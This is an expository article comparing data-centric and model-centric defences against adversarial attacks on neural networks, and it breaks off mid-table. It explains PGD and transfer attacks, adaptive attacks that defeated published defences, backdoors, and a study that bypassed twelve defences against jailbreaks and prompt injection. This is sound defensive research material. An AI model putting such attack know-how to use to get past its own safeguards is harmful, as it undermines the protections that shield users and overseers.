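# Data-centric and model-centric defences against adversarial attacks on neural networks

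## Adversarial attacks and how a defence is tested

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program's outputs match a collection of examples. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make the network fail. In the best-known form, the attacker alters an input that the network handles correctly, such as a photograph, so slightly that a person notices nothing but the network's answer changes. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first demonstrated this in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and named the altered inputs adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that the network gets it wrong, although the correct answer has not changed.

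Some defences generate new training data, usually from attacks, and retrain the whole network on it. Others identify the parts of the network that an attack exploits and change only those. Comparing the two approaches requires knowing what the parts of a network are and how to tell whether a defence works, and the latter has turned out to be surprisingly hard.

### From training data to output

Training data for a classifier consist of pairs (x, y), where x is an input such as an image or a text and y is its correct label. A loss function L measures how far the network's output for x is from y. Training computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each weight changed a little, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, write this step as θ := θ − α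 ∂C/∂θ, where θ is the weights, α is the step size, and C is the loss plus a penalty that keeps weights from growing large. Training repeats the step many times over the whole data set.

After training, the weights stay fixed. An input passes through a series of layers, each of which computes a set of numbers, its activations, from those of the layer before. The last layer produces one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the network's answer. The activations depend on the input as well as the weights, so an attacker who can alter only the input can still change the activations, within the limits set by the weights.

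The smallest internal unit is the neuron. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, a layer slides one small grid of weights across the picture and computes a weighted sum at every position. The resulting map is called a channel, and it responds to one pattern wherever that pattern occurs. Transformers, the design behind most language models, contain attention heads. For each piece of the text, a head computes how relevant the other pieces are and passes on a mixture of their contents, weighted by relevance.

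A direction in activation space is a fixed weighted sum of neurons. For example, if a layer has two neurons with activations 1 and 2, the pair (1, 2) is a point in a plane, and the direction (0.6, 0.8) assigns that point the value 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) counts neurons, channels and directions as units, since each can yield a single number per input, and leaves out attention heads as larger components. Heads also count as units here, because a researcher can single out a head and set its output to zero (an ablation).

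It is unclear whether to examine single neurons or directions that combine many of them. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) matched single units of a scene classifier to object concepts. Szegedy and colleagues collected the images that most strongly activated single neurons and did the same for randomly chosen directions. Judging by eye, they found that the images in both sets shared visual features equally well. If this holds generally, a weakness may be spread over many neurons, none of which has to look suspicious on its own.

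### Four kinds of attack

Small image perturbations are the oldest of the attacks relevant here. Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples for every network and every image they tried, and altered a series of photographs so that a well-known image classifier labelled all of them "ostrich". Random noise does far less damage. Noise that made handwritten digits barely readable still left the classifier right about half the time, while a computed distortion about a sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero.

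Words can't be changed by small amounts as pixels can, so attacks on text classifiers replace them with synonyms. *Better Robustness by More Coverage* (2020) tests two such attacks, PWWS and TextFooler. Both use the model's predictions to search for substitutions that flip the predicted label without drastically changing the meaning. It is harder to guarantee that the correct label still applies than with pixel changes, because one synonym can shift the tone of a review.

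A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to comply with a request its designers meant it to refuse. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, where the user works against the designer, from prompt injections, where a third party plants instructions that work against the user. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, instead of accuracy.

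In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the network associates a pattern, called the trigger, with a label of the attacker's choice. The network behaves normally without the trigger, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. NIST, the US standards agency, classifies attacks on a model's training as poisoning and attacks on a finished model as evasion.

### Measuring the worst case

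Any claim of robustness needs a limit on what the attacker can change, because an unlimited attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. The perturbation set S is the set of changes the attacker may make. For images, researchers often let every pixel change by at most ε, commonly 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about eight of the 256 brightness levels. Other sets allow large changes to very few pixels. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) describes an attack that changed one pixel per image and fooled three networks on 70.97% of the test images. For text, S might be a list of permitted synonyms.

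Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under attack. For n test inputs,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\delta \in S}\ \mathbb{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right]$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the network f gives the correct label and 0 if it does not. The minimum makes the standard strict, since a single successful alteration is enough for the input to count as lost. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the same idea in terms of the loss:

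$$\rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

This is the worst loss the attacker can cause on each example, averaged over the data. Adversarial training trains a network on adversarial examples generated afresh at each step, to find weights θ that make this average small.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that the maximum usually cannot be computed exactly for a real network. Random trials are no substitute, because a system that fails once in a billion cases has a 99.9% chance of passing a million of them. Testers therefore run an attack and report the accuracy that remains. For the tested inputs, this figure is an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest possible attack, since a better attack can lower it.

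The standard attack on image classifiers is projected gradient descent (PGD). Where training holds the data fixed and moves the weights so that the loss falls, PGD holds the weights fixed and moves the input so that the loss rises:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

For each pixel, the gradient gives the direction in which the loss increases. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the same step α. The projection Π then pulls back any pixel that has left the permitted range, and the loop repeats.

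A linear classifier with two inputs is small enough to attack by hand. Let its weights be (2, −1), and let a positive score mean class A and a negative score class B. The input (0.3, 0.2), which belongs to class A, is classified correctly, with a score of 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.4. Suppose the attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.2. The score falls fastest if the first coordinate decreases and the second increases. With a step of 0.1, PGD moves the input to (0.2, 0.3), where the score is 0.1, and then to (0.1, 0.4), where it is −0.2. A third step would exceed the limit, and the projection would return the input to (0.1, 0.4). The score has fallen by 0.6 and is now negative, so the classifier assigns the input to class B.

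The score can fall by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which here is 0.2 × (2 + 1) = 0.6. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used this to explain why images are so vulnerable. With n inputs and an average absolute weight m, the score can change by up to εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though each input changes by at most ε. An ε of 0.01 can lower the score by only 0.03 in the example above, but by 30 with 2,000 inputs of the same average absolute weight. Random noise rarely lowers the score this much, because most of its effects cancel out. On a linear model that distinguished handwritten threes from sevens, the computed perturbation (with ε = 0.25) raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

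For a linear model, one full-sized step produces the worst-case perturbation. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the input moves, so attacks such as PGD take many small steps. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered closely. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they could not rule out isolated points with higher loss.

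### What the attacker knows

PGD needs access to the network's weights to compute gradients. Attacks with this access are called white-box attacks. In a transfer attack, the attacker has no access to the target, so they build adversarial examples on a substitute network and hope that these also fool the target. In a query attack, the attacker sends inputs to the target and uses the replies to guide the search for an adversarial example. The replies may include scores for every label or only the predicted label.

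Security engineers normally assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, a rule that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, and Carlini and colleagues apply it to defences against adversarial attacks. A network that is robust to white-box attacks is also robust to weaker attackers, but the reverse does not hold. For example, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, kept 64% accuracy under transfer attacks but 46% under white-box attacks.

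If transferred adversarial examples lower a network's accuracy more than a white-box attack does, the white-box test is flawed. One image defence, thermometer encoding, converted each pixel's brightness into a string of ones and zeros, which left PGD without a usable gradient. Combined with adversarial training, it appeared to keep 80% accuracy against a white-box attack, but examples transferred from another network reduced this to 67%. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%, lower than with adversarial training alone.

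### Old examples and new attacks

A static evaluation tests a defended network on adversarial examples made earlier against another network, often the undefended version of the same one. This takes little computation, but it tends to make the defence look stronger than it is, because each example was found by searching against particular weights. In the two-weight example, (0.1, 0.4) is the worst permitted point because the first weight is positive and the second negative; other weights can have their worst point elsewhere. Attacks that look for the smallest sufficient change also leave their examples just across the boundary between two labels, so a slight shift of that boundary can put them back on the correct side. Almost any change to a network will therefore make some old examples fail, whether or not it makes new ones harder to find.

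In an early experiment, Szegedy and colleagues trained two small, undefended digit classifiers with layers of different widths. Examples that fooled the narrower network every time fooled the wider one only 6.6% of the time. *Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention* (2023) took adversarial texts that all succeeded against one text classifier and fed them to the same model with dropout, which switches off units at random. Only 46.56% still worked. In a static evaluation, dropout would appear to stop more than half of the attacks.

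Ordinary fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further for a new task, shows that the error can even have the wrong sign. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) found that 71.3% of the texts that had fooled the original models also fooled their fine-tuned descendants. On the old texts alone, the descendants look somewhat safer. Yet when the researchers attacked the fine-tuned models afresh, those built on BERT, a widely used language model, were on average easier to fool than their originals, with a 12.60% increase in the attack success rate. (Models built on another design, Electra, moved the other way.)

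An attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how the defence works. One such attack defeated stochastic activation pruning, a defence that sets randomly chosen neurons to zero on every run. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step, computed from one random draw of neurons. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws at each step, which largely cancelled out the randomness, and reduced accuracy from a reportedly robust level to 0% at ε = 0.031.

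That defence was one of nine from a single 2018 conference that Athalye and colleagues examined. Seven of them worked by spoiling the gradients that attacks rely on, and the team broke six of those completely and one partly. One of the two they did not break was the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. Testing improved afterwards, but not enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen newer defences, almost all of which had been published with adaptive tests. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Similar failures have since occurred with language models. Nasr and colleagues bypassed twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most with success rates above 90%, although most of the original papers had reported rates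 near zero.

Static tests persist partly because adaptive attacks are laborious to design. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs an attack fitted to it. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) is a later benchmark that tests this claim by requiring language-model agents to break published image defences on their own. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) reports that most evaluations of defences for AI agents are still static.

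## What the two terms mean and where the line between them runs

A data-centric defence constructs new training data and retrains all or most of the network on it, while a model-centric defence locates the internal units responsible for a weakness and changes only those. These definitions can be difficult to apply because "model-centric" has a wider meaning elsewhere in machine learning and some defences have features of both kinds.

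### New data, unchanged training

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, state the data-centric task formally. (They call their own method Data-centric Robust Learning.) The defender starts with a data set D, an architecture H and a training algorithm, and may change only the data. The aim is to find a new data set D′ from which training produces a network h with as few errors as possible:

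$$\min_{D'}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[h(x_i)\neq y_i\right],\qquad h=\text{train}(H,D')$$

This sum includes examples from D and adversarial examples that the defender has not seen. Because errors on D count, a D′ that makes the network robust but ruins its clean accuracy is a poor solution.

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting the Potential of Datasets*, define the task in nearly the same way, but they do not let D′ contain more examples than D. In their preferred version of CIFAR-10, every image was altered. One in five had an adversarial perturbation, and the rest had a corruption such as rain, snow or noise. Yang and colleagues had no such limit and expanded the same data set from 50,000 images to 150,000.

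In practice, the training procedure rarely stays entirely fixed. In *Towards Efficient Data-Centric Robust Machine Learning with Noise-based Augmentation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe data-centric work as designing data for a fixed architecture and loss function. But they also tuned the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of the training steps at each stage, and gained about 2–3% by repeatedly resetting the rate to a high value. Yang and colleagues start from networks that have already had ordinary training. They also choose the examples for each pass using the network's current confidence in them, so the training data depend on the network's own weights. The survey *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence* (2023) refers to "blurred boundaries between data and model".

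Researchers disagree about adversarial training for a similar reason. Yang and colleagues list it among data-centric approaches, Zhong and colleagues classify it as optimising the training process, and Liu and colleagues do not allow it in a data-centric setting. Adversarial training generates each batch of examples by attacking the current weights, so it never produces a finished D′ that someone else could use for ordinary training. Data-centric Robust Learning does produce one, because it runs the attack once, before training starts. The definition at the top of this section requires only that the defender construct new data and retrain the network on it, so adversarial training counts as data-centric here.

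### A trained network with a few changed units

A model-centric defence starts from trained weights θ. The defender measures how much each unit contributes to the weakness (locating), selects a set of units U*, and changes only those (editing). The new weights θ′ therefore satisfy

$$\theta'_j=\theta_j\quad\text{for every weight } j \text{ outside } U^{*}$$

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, apply this to classifiers that detect toxic comments. Their main classifiers have 144 attention heads each. They first collect texts on which an attack has succeeded. Then they set the output of one head u at a time to zero and record how the loss on those texts changes:

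$$\Delta_u = L(f_\theta\setminus u)-L(f_\theta)$$

Here f_θ is the original network and f_θ∖u is the same network without the head. A negative value means that the classifier does better on the attacked texts without the head. The defence ranks all the heads and switches off the few with the most negative values whenever the classifier runs, with no further training. The network has 144 heads, so switching off one removes at most 1/144 of its weights, which is less than 1%.

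### What "model-centric" means elsewhere

The wider meaning comes from a debate that Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, started by calling for more work on data. In his letter *Data-Centric AI Development, Part 2*, he wrote that "AI systems = Code + Data", where code includes models and algorithms. Researchers had spent decades improving the code while holding the data fixed, an approach Ng called model-centric and, in a talk, "software-centric". He argued that many teams, especially those with fewer than 10,000 examples, would progress faster by improving the data, for example by checking that different people label images consistently.

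*Data Lineage Inference* (2024) defines model-centric AI as selecting a suitable type of model, learning algorithm and hyperparameters (settings an engineer chooses before training). The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka gives new architectures and loss functions as typical results of this work. Yang and colleagues likewise call loss-function design model-centric.

A defence that replaces the loss function and retrains every weight is therefore model-centric only in the wider sense, because it doesn't involve locating units. Editing trained weights has no obvious place in Ng's equation, since they are the product of code and data rather than either one. From here on, "model-centric defence" means locating and changing units.

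Mixing up the two senses can reverse the meaning of a result. Zhong and colleagues concede that their improvements do not match those of the best model-centric techniques. The techniques they mean include adversarial training, which changes every weight, so this is not a point in favour of editing.

### Three questions in one contrast

The contrast between the two approaches combines three questions:

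- Does the defender construct a data set or a diagnosis of the network?
- How many of the network's weights change?
- Does the choice of weights rest on a causal claim, namely that these units help the attack succeed and that changing them would make it fail?

In the clearest cases, the answers go together. Retraining on new data changes every weight and requires no theory of where the weakness is, whereas editing uses such a theory to choose a few weights to change. The table includes several other combinations.

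| Defence | What the defender constructs | Weights that change | Causal claim about the weakness | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on a new data set | Data | All | No | Data-centric |
| Adversarial training with a modified loss | Data | All | No | Data-centric |
| Fine-tuning only the last layer on attack data, without a diagnosis | Data | One layer | No | Mixed |
| Pruning neurons that contribute little to accuracy | A ranking by usefulness | Those of the pruned neurons | No | Neither |
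| Zeroing heads that a test on adversarial examples has singled out | A diagnosis | Those of the selected heads | Yes | Model-centric |

Modifying the loss changes the training objective but not which weights training can adjust. In one variant of their method, Yang and colleagues add a penalty for differences between the network's outputs on an image and on its adversarial version. Training still adjusts all the weights, and the defender makes no assumption about which of them the attack exploits.

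Fine-tuning only the last layer changes far fewer weights than training the whole network, but a developer would usually choose that layer because it is convenient to train, and the attack may do its damage much earlier in the network. This kind of defence is mixed, meaning that it trains on attack data but restricts the attack or the update to selected parts of the network. A mixed defence can also include a diagnosis. *I-GUARD* (Mamta and Cocarascu, 2025) first identifies parameters responsible for adversarial errors and then fine-tunes a small fraction of the network.

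Pruning, which removes neurons or weights, can be the same operation as an edit. *Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that removing redundant neurons has sometimes improved robustness. If a developer removes them only because they are redundant, any gain in robustness is a side effect, and the developer has no particular reason to expect it on another network.

Fine-pruning, a defence against backdoors tested in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (2021), is harder to classify. It removes neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs, then fine-tunes the rest of the network. The rationale is that a backdoor responds only to its trigger, so it probably relies on neurons that ordinary inputs leave idle. This is a causal claim about the weakness, though the defender has not observed those neurons with the trigger present. The pruning step is therefore closer to a model-centric defence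 than pruning for efficiency is, although the fine-tuning goes beyond an edit.

An edit to a model can be closer to a model-centric defence even if the defender has to generate adversarial examples first. Furniturewala and Zubiaga use their attacked texts to measure the heads and never train on them. DeepCloak, an image defence described in Akhtar and Mian's survey, does train on adversarial images, but only in an extra layer inserted just before the classification step. The layer is trained on pairs of clean and adversarial images, so that its largest weights mark the features that attacks disturb most. DeepCloak then sets those weights to zero, which blocks the features. It is also closer to a model-centric defence, because the training serves to find the features and the classifier itself does not learn from the adversarial images.

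Both methods still depend on the attack that supplied the examples. A different attack might exploit other heads or features, which the diagnosis would miss. Editing a network can therefore produce a defence fitted to known attacks, a problem critics usually associate with retraining.

Kulkarni and Weng, in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, rank neurons by their importance to the output classes. Units that are important to a class may or may not be responsible for a weakness. In the classifiers that Furniturewala and Zubiaga trained on human-written comments, the head that mattered most for correct answers was also the one that the attack exploited most. In those trained on machine-generated text, the heads that mattered for correct answers hardly overlapped with the heads that the attack exploited.

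The three questions matter to different arguments for choosing one approach over the other. The resources a defence needs depend largely on how much data the defender must generate and how much training follows. The argument that an edit will work against new attacks depends on the causal claim. A small edit based on a wrong diagnosis could need very few resources and still give no protection against new attacks.

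### Purification and detection

Some defences leave both the training data and the network alone. Input purification alters each input to try to remove the perturbation, for example by compressing an image. A detector tries to recognise adversarial inputs so that the system can reject them. Yang and colleagues point out that both can be combined with retraining. A defender could also add them to an edited network.

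*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) presents a detector for automated driving that compares the outputs of two networks on the same camera image. One network draws boxes around objects and the other traces their outlines. The detector counts the objects on which the two networks agree in both position and label, and divides this count by the number of objects each network found. It combines the two ratios into a single score and flags the image if the score is too low. The method requires no adversarial training data, no additional training and no knowledge of which units an attack exploits.

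*Fight Perturbations with Perturbations* (2021) presents a purification method that does look inside the network. It measures how much each neuron contributes to correct classification. The paper reports that almost all attacks suppress the influential neurons and strengthen the others, so the defence adds a perturbation to the input that has the opposite effect. Like an edit, the method involves a diagnosis and a causal claim, but it falls outside the model-centric category because it doesn't change any weights.

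### Older classifications

Earlier authors divided defences differently. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, separate defences that require retraining from those that do not. They describe the latter as a gatekeeper g placed in front of the finished network f, so the protected system computes f(g(x)). Editing the finished network doesn't require retraining either, but it does not fit this scheme because it changes f itself. One of their defences replaces every variable name in a program with an "unknown" symbol. This is input purification if the developer does it only when the network is in use, and a data-centric defence if the developer also does it to the training programs and retrains the network.

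Akhtar and Mian sort defences into three groups, according to whether the defender modifies the training or input, modifies the network itself, or attaches an external add-on. Adversarial training appears in all three. Its basic form counts as modified training, the version by Mądry and colleagues as a change to the network, and a version in which a second network learns to generate the perturbations as an add-on. *A Useful Taxonomy for Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) describes adversarial training as a form of data augmentation, but also reports a scheme that groups it with regularisation and provable defences under "robust optimization".

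Other classifications depend on when the defence acts. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) distinguishes proactive defences, which make the classifier itself more robust, from reactive ones. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which describes a software library for testing and defending models, uses the terms "model hardening" and "runtime detection", and counts adding new training data as hardening. Retraining and editing are both proactive, so this division does not help in choosing between them.

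*Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* comes closest to dividing defences into data-based, model-based and detection-based groups. It puts data pre-processing, reconstruction of the model's parameters and backdoor detection in separate groups. However, its reconstruction group includes both fine-pruning and a method that retrains the network under the guidance of a second, "teacher" network. None of these schemes depends on why a defender changed particular weights.

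### Two networks with identical weights

Suppose two defenders start from the same network and end up with the same weights, one by retraining and the other by editing. This could happen with the linear classifier from the previous section, which has weights (2, −1) and misclassified the input (0.3, 0.2) when an attacker could change each coordinate by up to 0.2. The attacker can lower the score by 0.6, and the second weight accounts for 0.2 of that, so the editor sets that weight to zero. With weights (2, 0), the input scores 0.6 and the attacker can lower the score by only 0.4, so the attack fails.

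The other defender adds a copy of every training example with the sign of its second coordinate reversed. The sign of that coordinate then no longer predicts the class, so retraining drives its weight towards zero. If the first weight ends at 2, the two classifiers are identical.

If a data-centric and a model-centric defence produce networks that give the same answer to every input, those networks have the same clean accuracy, robust accuracy and remaining weaknesses. The two terms therefore describe only how a defence is made, and any claim about how well it protects a network has to be tested on the finished network, however plausible the method.

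The route still determines what resources the defence requires and what the defender learns. An editor with a correct diagnosis knows why the attack worked and may be able to predict how the network will respond to untried attacks. The other defender could have an equally robust network but be unable to predict this.

In large networks, editing and retraining will almost never produce the same network by chance. Zeroing five of 144 heads can produce about 481 million different networks, while retraining can move each of the roughly 110 million weights in the smaller toxicity classifier to almost any value. An engineer could deliberately get the same result by computing the difference between the original and retrained weights and adding it to the original network in a single step. The defence would still be data-centric, even though the change would look like an edit, because the new weights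 would have come from training data and not from a diagnosis.

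## Regenerating the data and retraining the network

Adversarial training, which attacks the network throughout training, is the best-known data-centric defence and the one to which others are usually compared. Some defenders instead generate the adversarial examples once, before training, and others try to edit the training images to remove the patterns that attacks exploit. Researchers have also improved adversarial training by adding artificial images to the training data, and developers of language models apply a similar procedure to prompts.

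### Attack, train, repeat

Adversarial training looks for the weights that minimise ρ(θ), the average worst-case loss from the first section:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

One search sits inside another here. The inner search changes the input to raise the loss, and the outer search changes the weights to lower it. Mądry and colleagues alternate between them:

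1. Take a small batch of training images.
2. Start from a random point within the permitted range around each image and run PGD against the current weights.
3. Replace each image with its adversarial version and keep the correct label.
4. Update all the weights once to lower the loss on the altered images.
5. Continue with the next batch, and attack the new weights.

Step 4 treats the altered images as fixed, but changing the weights also changes which alteration is worst, so the update might not lower ρ(θ). Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, shows that for smooth loss functions, a weight update that lowers the loss at the worst-case input also lowers the worst-case loss, provided the step is small enough. The theorem's conditions are not met in practice, because the loss of a real network has kinks and PGD only approximates the maximum. Mądry and colleagues therefore also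 measured the loss on fresh adversarial examples, and found that it fell steadily during training.

The two-weight classifier from the first section shows why the attack has to be repeated. Its weights are (2, −1), and PGD moved the input (0.3, 0.2) to (0.1, 0.4), where the score is −0.2. Suppose the loss is the negative of the score. A training step of size 1 adds the adversarial input to the weights, which become (2.1, −0.6) after one step and (2.2, −0.2) after two. The worst permitted input is still (0.1, 0.4), but it now scores 0.14, so the attack fails. A third step makes the weights (2.3, 0.2). Because the second weight is now positive, lowering the second coordinate reduces the score, and the worst permitted input becomes (0.1, 0).

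If training kept using the old adversarial input, the weights would reach (3, 3) after ten steps. The old input would then score 1.5 and the worst permitted input only 0.3, so testing on the old input would make the classifier look five times safer than it is.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues let each pixel change by up to eight brightness levels and ran seven steps of PGD before every weight update, a computational load that several variants try to reduce. The resulting network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. It kept 50.0% accuracy under the seven-step attack used in training and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. On handwritten digits, where the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, their network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest white-box attack they tried, which ran for 100 steps from each of 20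 random starting points.

These results depended on the strength of the attack used in training. A network trained on examples from a single gradient step with a large ε fitted that narrow set of examples. It did poorly on clean images and had no robustness to PGD.

The size of the network also mattered. Adversarial training has to separate the whole box of permitted changes around each point, not just the points themselves as in ordinary training, and this can require a much more complicated boundary. Some of the smallest networks could not learn such a boundary and predicted the same class for every input.

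### Adversarial examples made once

A defender who makes the adversarial examples before training needs far fewer attack runs. Liu and colleagues built a data set this way for a 2022 contest and finished eighth of 3,691 teams. To decide which methods to use, they altered all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with one method at a time and trained a network on each version. Training on clean images gave 37.2% accuracy on the contest's adversarial images. Training on PGD images raised this to 78.6% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 99.2% to 73.0%. Training on images altered by a single gradient step gave 27.6% accuracy on the adversarial images, which was worse than training on clean images.

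Random Gaussian noise, which involves no attack, gave 64.3% accuracy on the adversarial images and 93.9% on the clean ones. The contest's adversarial images came from other networks, so this was a static evaluation. The success of plain noise confirms that such a test is much easier than a new attack on the network being tested.

Yang and colleagues developed the idea further in Data-centric Robust Learning (DRL). Their 150,000 images consist of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 originals and 100,000 adversarial examples from PGD attacks on normally trained networks. Training starts from a normally trained network and lasts 30 epochs, each using 50,000 pairs of a clean image and its adversarial version.

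The selection rule favours pairs that the network finds difficult. For a clean image x, its adversarial version x′ and the correct label y, the score is

$$M=\tfrac12\left[\left(F(x)_y-\max_{i\ne y}F(x)_i\right)+\left(F(x')_y-\max_{i\ne y}F(x')_i\right)\right]$$

where F(x)ᵢ is the probability that the network assigns to class i. Each bracket is the network's margin, which is its confidence in the correct class minus its confidence in the strongest wrong one. If the margin is 0.5 on the clean image and −0.3 on the adversarial one, M is 0.1. All scores start at zero, the method updates them after each batch, and every epoch uses the 50,000 pairs with the lowest scores. In the team's tests, this gave higher clean and robust accuracy than choosing the same number of pairs at random.

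The main evaluation used transfer attacks from normally trained substitutes. The attacker knew the original training data but not DRL's data set. The ensemble attack in the table targets several substitutes at once. WRN-28-10 is a wide convolutional network with 28 layers, and PreActResNet-18 is a smaller network with 18.

| Network | Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD transfer | Accuracy under ensemble transfer | Data used |
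|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | None | 93.85% | 49.46% | 10.18% | 0.05 million |
| WRN-28-10 | PGD adversarial training | 84.66% | 84.11% | 82.69% | 5 million |
| WRN-28-10 | DRL | 83.83% | 88.60% | 87.06% | 0.15 million |
| PreActResNet-18 | None | 91.68% | 59.44% | 17.58% | 0.05 million |
| PreActResNet-18 | PGD adversarial training | 78.88% | 78.26% | 77.13% | 5 million |
| PreActResNet-18 | DRL | 86.46% | 88.35% | 87.35% | 0.15 million |

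DRL did better than adversarial training against every transfer attack in the study. Yang and colleagues also claim higher clean accuracy, which holds for the smaller network but not for WRN-28-10.

The last column counts different things for the two methods. For adversarial training, the 5 million is the number of new examples made, at 50,000 in each of 100 epochs. For DRL, the 0.15 million is the size of the stored data set, including the original images, although training uses each stored image many times. It is fairer to compare the number of adversarial examples made, which is 50 times smaller for DRL.

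The DRL networks are more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, although an attack should not make images easier to classify. PGD uses the correct label to compute each perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about that label. A network trained on a fixed set of such perturbations could learn to use this information to classify images. Mądry and colleagues describe a similar effect, known as label leaking, in networks trained on single-step attacks. If this is the explanation, some of DRL's accuracy on attacked images comes from recognising perturbations made using normally trained networks, and would disappear if the attacker made them differently.

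The tests with better-informed attackers fit this explanation. The WRN-28-10 network kept 90.71% accuracy against an attacker who knew only its architecture. Accuracy fell to 53.12% when the attacker knew DRL's data set, and to 34.69% when the attacker knew both the data set and the loss function. Yang and colleagues call the last case extreme and close to a white-box attack. But DRL's basic version uses cross-entropy, the most common loss for classifiers, so an attacker with the data set could easily guess the loss function.

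Even these figures may be too high. Accuracy was 62.55% against an attacker who knew the data set and the architecture, higher than against one who knew only the data set. An attacker can always ignore what they know about the architecture, so a stronger attack than the one that gave 62.55% must have been available.

DRL gave almost no protection against an attacker who could query the network repeatedly. After 100 queries per image, the WRN-28-10 network kept 58.69% accuracy, compared with 48.85% without a defence. After 2,500 queries it kept 1.91%, compared with 0.17%. Adding a separate defence that distorts the scores the attacker receives raised accuracy to 78.56%, but that defence alone achieved 71.76%.

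A stronger version of DRL adds 50,000 artificial images, three more attack methods, image corruptions and a penalty for inconsistent outputs. It reached 96.74% accuracy on clean images and 95.92% under the ensemble attack, but an attacker who knew its data set and loss reduced accuracy to 31.47%. One-off examples can therefore protect a network well against attackers who train substitutes on public data, as long as the defender keeps the new data set secret.

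### Removing fragile patterns from the data

DRL adds attacked images and leaves the original ones as they were. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, instead changed the images so that ordinary training would have less to learn that an attacker could exploit. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted change:

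$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\,f(x)\right]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta\in S}y\,f(x+\delta)\right]\ge\gamma>0$$

Suppose one pixel averages 0.5 in one class and −0.5 in the other, while a second pixel averages 0.1 and −0.1. Both predict the class. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.2 can reduce the first average from 0.5 to 0.3, which still indicates the right class, but can change the second from 0.1 to −0.1, which indicates the wrong one. Ordinary training does not discourage the network from using the second pixel, because it improves accuracy on clean data.

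To build a "robustified" data set, Ilyas and colleagues start with an adversarially trained network. Let g(x) be the activations in its last layer before the scores. For each training image x, they pick another training image at random and change its pixels until the network represents it almost as it represents x:

$$\min_{x_r}\ \lVert g(x_r)-g(x)\rVert_2$$

The new image x_r gets the label of x. The features that the robust network uses match that label, while the rest of x_r comes from an unrelated image and so has no consistent relation to the label. A new network then trains on these images using standard training.

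The team tested the results on the original CIFAR-10 test images. They limited the perturbation's overall length (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), so these figures are not comparable with the ones above.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, length 0.25 | Robust accuracy, length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
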